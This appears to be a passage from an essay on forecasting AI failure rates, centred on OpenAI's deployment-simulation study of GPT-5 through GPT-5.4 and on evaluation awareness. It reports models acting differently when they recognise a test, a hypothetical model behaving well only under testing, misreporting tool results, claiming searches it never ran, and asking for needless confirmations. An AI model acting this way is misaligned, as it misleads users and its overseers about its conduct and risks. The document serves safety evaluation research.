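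The group also considers a model that deliberately behaves well during testing. Such a model would probably misjudge occasionally whether it was being tested, so its estimated risk should be higher than that of a harmless model, even if neither ever fails in testing. This difference is a good reason to develop methods for estimating failure rates too low to observe, but it does not help a developer who can only extrapolate from the model's behaviour in tests.

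The case for extrapolation is fairly strong for S. The developer sees about 16 S failures a year, can trace their causes, and can write queries that cover those causes. It can then estimate the probability of failure from each cause before and after repairs, and later compare the total with the number of failures that occur. Causes that account for a large share of S failures will probably have shown up among those 16. For example, a cause of 20% of S failures has only about a 3% chance of being absent. The objection still applies to less common causes, especially in a new model that people use in new ways.

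The objection is much stronger for C, because C has never happened and nobody knows whether the test queries include its causes. Suppose the developer knows of some ways that C could happen and correctly estimates their combined rate at 1 in 100 billion conversations. After repairs, the estimate falls to 1 in 200 billion, and the suite seems to have halved the rate of C. But if C really occurred once in 10 billion conversations before the repairs, the known causes accounted for only a tenth of that rate, and the repairs reduced it by 5%. A high estimate for the known causes would still be a good reason to hold back a release, since unknown causes can only add to the risk, but a low estimate doesn't show that C is rare.

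## Forecasting failure rates before release and checking them afterwards

A developer that estimates a failure rate before release can publish the estimate and later compare it with the rate observed in use. If the developer forecasts that 20 in every 100,000 replies will contain a certain failure, readers can later see whether the forecast was wrong and by how much. A pass rate of 97% is much harder to check this way, because even a harmful release does not contradict it.

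Before release, the developer states the expected rate of each kind of failure and fixes the method of measuring it, including the instructions for the grader. After release, it applies the same method to real conversations and publishes how far off the forecast was. If the developer could change the method afterwards, it could make almost any forecast look accurate. For example, if it forecast 20 failures and found 30, a slightly narrower definition of failure might reduce the count to 20.

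To forecast the effect of a test suite, the developer needs two failure rates, for example 20 failures per 100,000 replies without the suite's repairs and 10 with them. Only the repaired model is released, so the developer can check only the second rate against real conversations. The developer can trust the first only if the forecasting method was accurate on earlier releases. The same applies to the forecast for a model that the suite blocks from release.

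An accurate forecast also doesn't prove that the measured rate is right. If a grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though users encounter twice as many failures as the developer reports.

### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's researchers have tried this kind of forecast on ChatGPT. In *deployment simulation*, an unreleased model answers real past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out five steps:

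1. Take a random sample of messages that users sent to an earlier model, remove identifying details, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for every kind, and use its frequency in the simulated replies as the forecast.
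5. After release, grade real replies with the same instructions. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

Because the sample comes from ordinary use, evaluators don't have to guess how common each situation is. They could also give the same conversations to the model with and without the suite's repairs, so that a change in users could not explain any difference in failure rates.

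The researchers tested the method on GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as extremist propaganda, and most of the others concerned deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Another OpenAI model graded the replies. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the rates may not hold for them.

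The researchers already had the results for the three earlier models when they did the analysis. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's standard tests, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of harmful content, giving 27 comparisons over three changes of model. In 13 of them, the rate of that content in actual use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the standard test in seven (54%). Across all categories, including those the standard test does not cover, the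 simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the standard test nine times. Developers cannot know before release which rates will change a lot, so they cannot reserve the simulation for the cases where it works best.

Even the gap between 92% and 54% rests on few cases. The simulation was right five times when the standard test was wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time. Three of the five cases concerned extremist content. No model had failed the standard test there, so it predicted no change and the researchers marked it wrong. That is a real weakness in the test, but all three errors share it, so they are not independent evidence.

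Predicting the rates themselves proved harder. The simplest rival forecast is that every failure will stay as common as it was in the previous model. For GPT-5.4 the simulation came closer than this in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The typical error was a factor of about 1.5 for both. These are five of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
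|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting claims as true while doubting them | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while claiming to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts would have been very useful to a developer. The last three were less accurate than assuming no change, and one of them entirely missed a near-tripling of emotional dependence. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

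The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and measured rates, on a logarithmic scale. But some failures are over 100 times as common as others, so any method that separates common failures from rare ones will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 when the old rates are used unchanged as the forecast.

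The forecasts that the team registered before release did not clearly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the standard test (p = 0.13). The April forecasts looked much better against the standard test (p = 0.006), but the team then found two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. Correcting them raised the p-value to 0.047, which the researchers say should not count as confirmation because they had already seen the results. Publishing all three versions makes the forecasts accountable, and few pass rates are published with a similar record.

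Their scoring rule also gives most weight to common failures. Misjudging how often GPT-5.4 would present doubtful claims as true hurt the score about 70 times as much as a better forecast of extremist content helped it. A method could score well and still be useless for forecasting severe failure S, so a developer should score severe failures separately.

### Where the errors came from

The largest forecasting error involved a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of three.

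To find the cause of the forecasting errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations in the simulation. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the failure rate in real use must come from the simulated environment. They then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of changes in what people ask. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

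They suspect that the software generating the simulated replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since changed it. This is encouraging, but only forecasts for later releases can show whether the change works. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If the environment halves a rate and a shift in users doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right by accident.

Failure rates also drift while a model is in service. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the model's standing instructions. A developer that compared one week before the new suite with one week after it could easily mistake this drift for the suite's effect. Testing both versions of the model on the same conversations avoids the problem, unless the simulated environment distorts one version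 more than the other, as an unrealistic browser tool might.

Tool use makes forecasting particularly difficult for agents, which may edit files or send requests hundreds of times in one task. Running an untested agent on live systems could cause the harm the forecast was meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 programming tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They then used a third model, GPT-5.4, to identify the real run in pairs of real and simulated runs. It chose the simulated run in 11.6% of pairs at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A later model may still detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

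### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can make a forecast wrong even if the tests cover the right situations. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of standard test runs as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The tests included mathematics and programming exams as well as safety tests, and were often recognizable by their format.

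This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which is different from noticing during the test. GPT-5.2 mentioned a test in its written reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. In the simulation, all measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use. This similarity to real use may be the method's clearest advantage over a fixed suite, although models can also recognise a test without mentioning it in writing.

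Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six of OpenAI's models behaved worse in a test than in use, though people usually worry about the reverse. They compared a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, and that they mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real tasks.

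A model's guess about the purpose of a test seems to have affected its results more than recognising that it was a test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of the runs where they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that it was a test, this made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results a long way in opposite directions. The researchers caution that the test situations only approximately match real ones and that they tested only six models.

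A suite's results can therefore improve with no change in how the model treats users. Suppose one version identifies the purpose correctly in 30% of runs and mistakes it for the other in the rest, while the next version identifies it correctly in 60%. At the success rates above, the pass rate would rise from 34% to 46%. The test still has some value, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on it tended to do better in real use. It also reports that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that a deployment is simulated, and that newer models are better at spotting these inconsistencies.

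Other developers have published less about how much test awareness changes results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% or less for earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much, so readers cannot tell whether to adjust a forecast up or down. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company acknowledges in its risk report that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

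### What single prompts and refusal rates miss

A test can also predict badly because it scores the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) says that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model did better on tests somebody built. It defines a safety test as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be, but many tests record only whether the model refused.

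In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's example of a user in crisis, for whom "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". Anthropic's remedy is to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and AIR 2024 needs such tests too.

Tests that use single prompts miss harm that develops over a conversation. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user plans a romance scam but presents it as helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look innocent by itself. Anthropic has a second model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The whole conversation counts as a failure if any of the tested model's replies is inappropriate.

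Single-prompt tests can greatly understate how often a model fails in longer conversations. If a model mishandles 1% of opening messages and 10% of follow-up messages, a single-prompt test would give a failure rate of 1%, but the model would fail in 35% of five-message conversations (1 − 0.99 × 0.9⁴). Repeating each prompt also matters. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found, as Angell and colleagues did, that models with similar scores on a few replies could differ considerably over many.

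Deployment simulation avoids part of this problem, because the new model replies in the middle of real conversations. But it writes only one reply, and the old model wrote the earlier ones. If the old model refused and the user gave up, the simulation cannot show whether the new model would have complied two messages later. In early experiments, OpenAI's researchers found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. But those forecasts concerned average use, and a few determined users could do severe harm without changing the average much.

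Anthropic also cautions that automated graders may pass a reply that contains harmful information because it also contains a warning. Checking a forecast after release would not reveal such mistakes, so people need to grade a sample of the replies independently.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's researchers developed deployment simulation and tested it on the company's own models, using its users' conversations and its graders. No independent replication seems to have appeared. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% and 54% figures but not that the method did not beat a forecast of unchanged rates.

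Outsiders can't access the private conversations, so the researchers also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. For 63.9% of model pairs, the forecasts correctly showed which model would fail less often. Guessing would be right for half.

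Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either, and graders use that reasoning to recognise deception. Without it, the average error for the deceptive behaviours was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though chance could explain the difference. With errors this large, outsiders could not tell whether the failure rate in any single category had halved, but the public data might still let them detect a tenfold increase.

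An outsider could make such a forecast but could not complete the fifth step alone, because only the developer can measure failures in real use. If the developer published the measured rates and the grading instructions, others could check their forecasts without seeing anyone's conversations. WildChat might not work as well for other companies' models, because all its conversations came from users of OpenAI's models.

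### Failures too rare for the simulation

For common failures, the developer can simulate enough replies before release to measure a change in the failure rate. Detecting a fall from 20 to 10 failures per 100,000 replies takes about 230,000 simulated replies from each version of the model, by the same calculation that gave 68 failures earlier.

The researchers acknowledge that severe failures may be much too rare for this. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has a 90% chance of containing none:

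(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

At a rate of one in 20 million, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing no S failures. If the new suite halves that rate, the chance rises to 97.5%. The developer will therefore almost certainly see no S failures from either version.

Because the researchers add half a failure to every count so that they can compare ratios, finding no S failures in a million would still give a forecast of 1 in 2 million, or 25 per release. That is ten times the true rate. The forecast would also be the same for both versions, so a suite that had halved S failures would appear to have had no effect. The developer should report such a result as an upper bound and say that the suite's effect on S is unknown.

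The search for new kinds of failure has a similar limit. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real replies and found no new kind. If their search catches anything that occurs at least ten times, as they assume, this rules out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. S is roughly 570 times rarer than that. The evidence that the search works is that it would have caught one fairly common behaviour, the calculator habit, in GPT-5.1.

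The researchers suggest selecting conversations where failures are more likely and then correcting for that selection, much as importance sampling does with replies. This could make it possible to detect S if the developer knows which conversations are dangerous. It cannot help with a failure that arises only when people use a new ability, because nobody asked the old model to use an ability it lacked. Catastrophic failure C might be of that kind. Even if it is not, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it.
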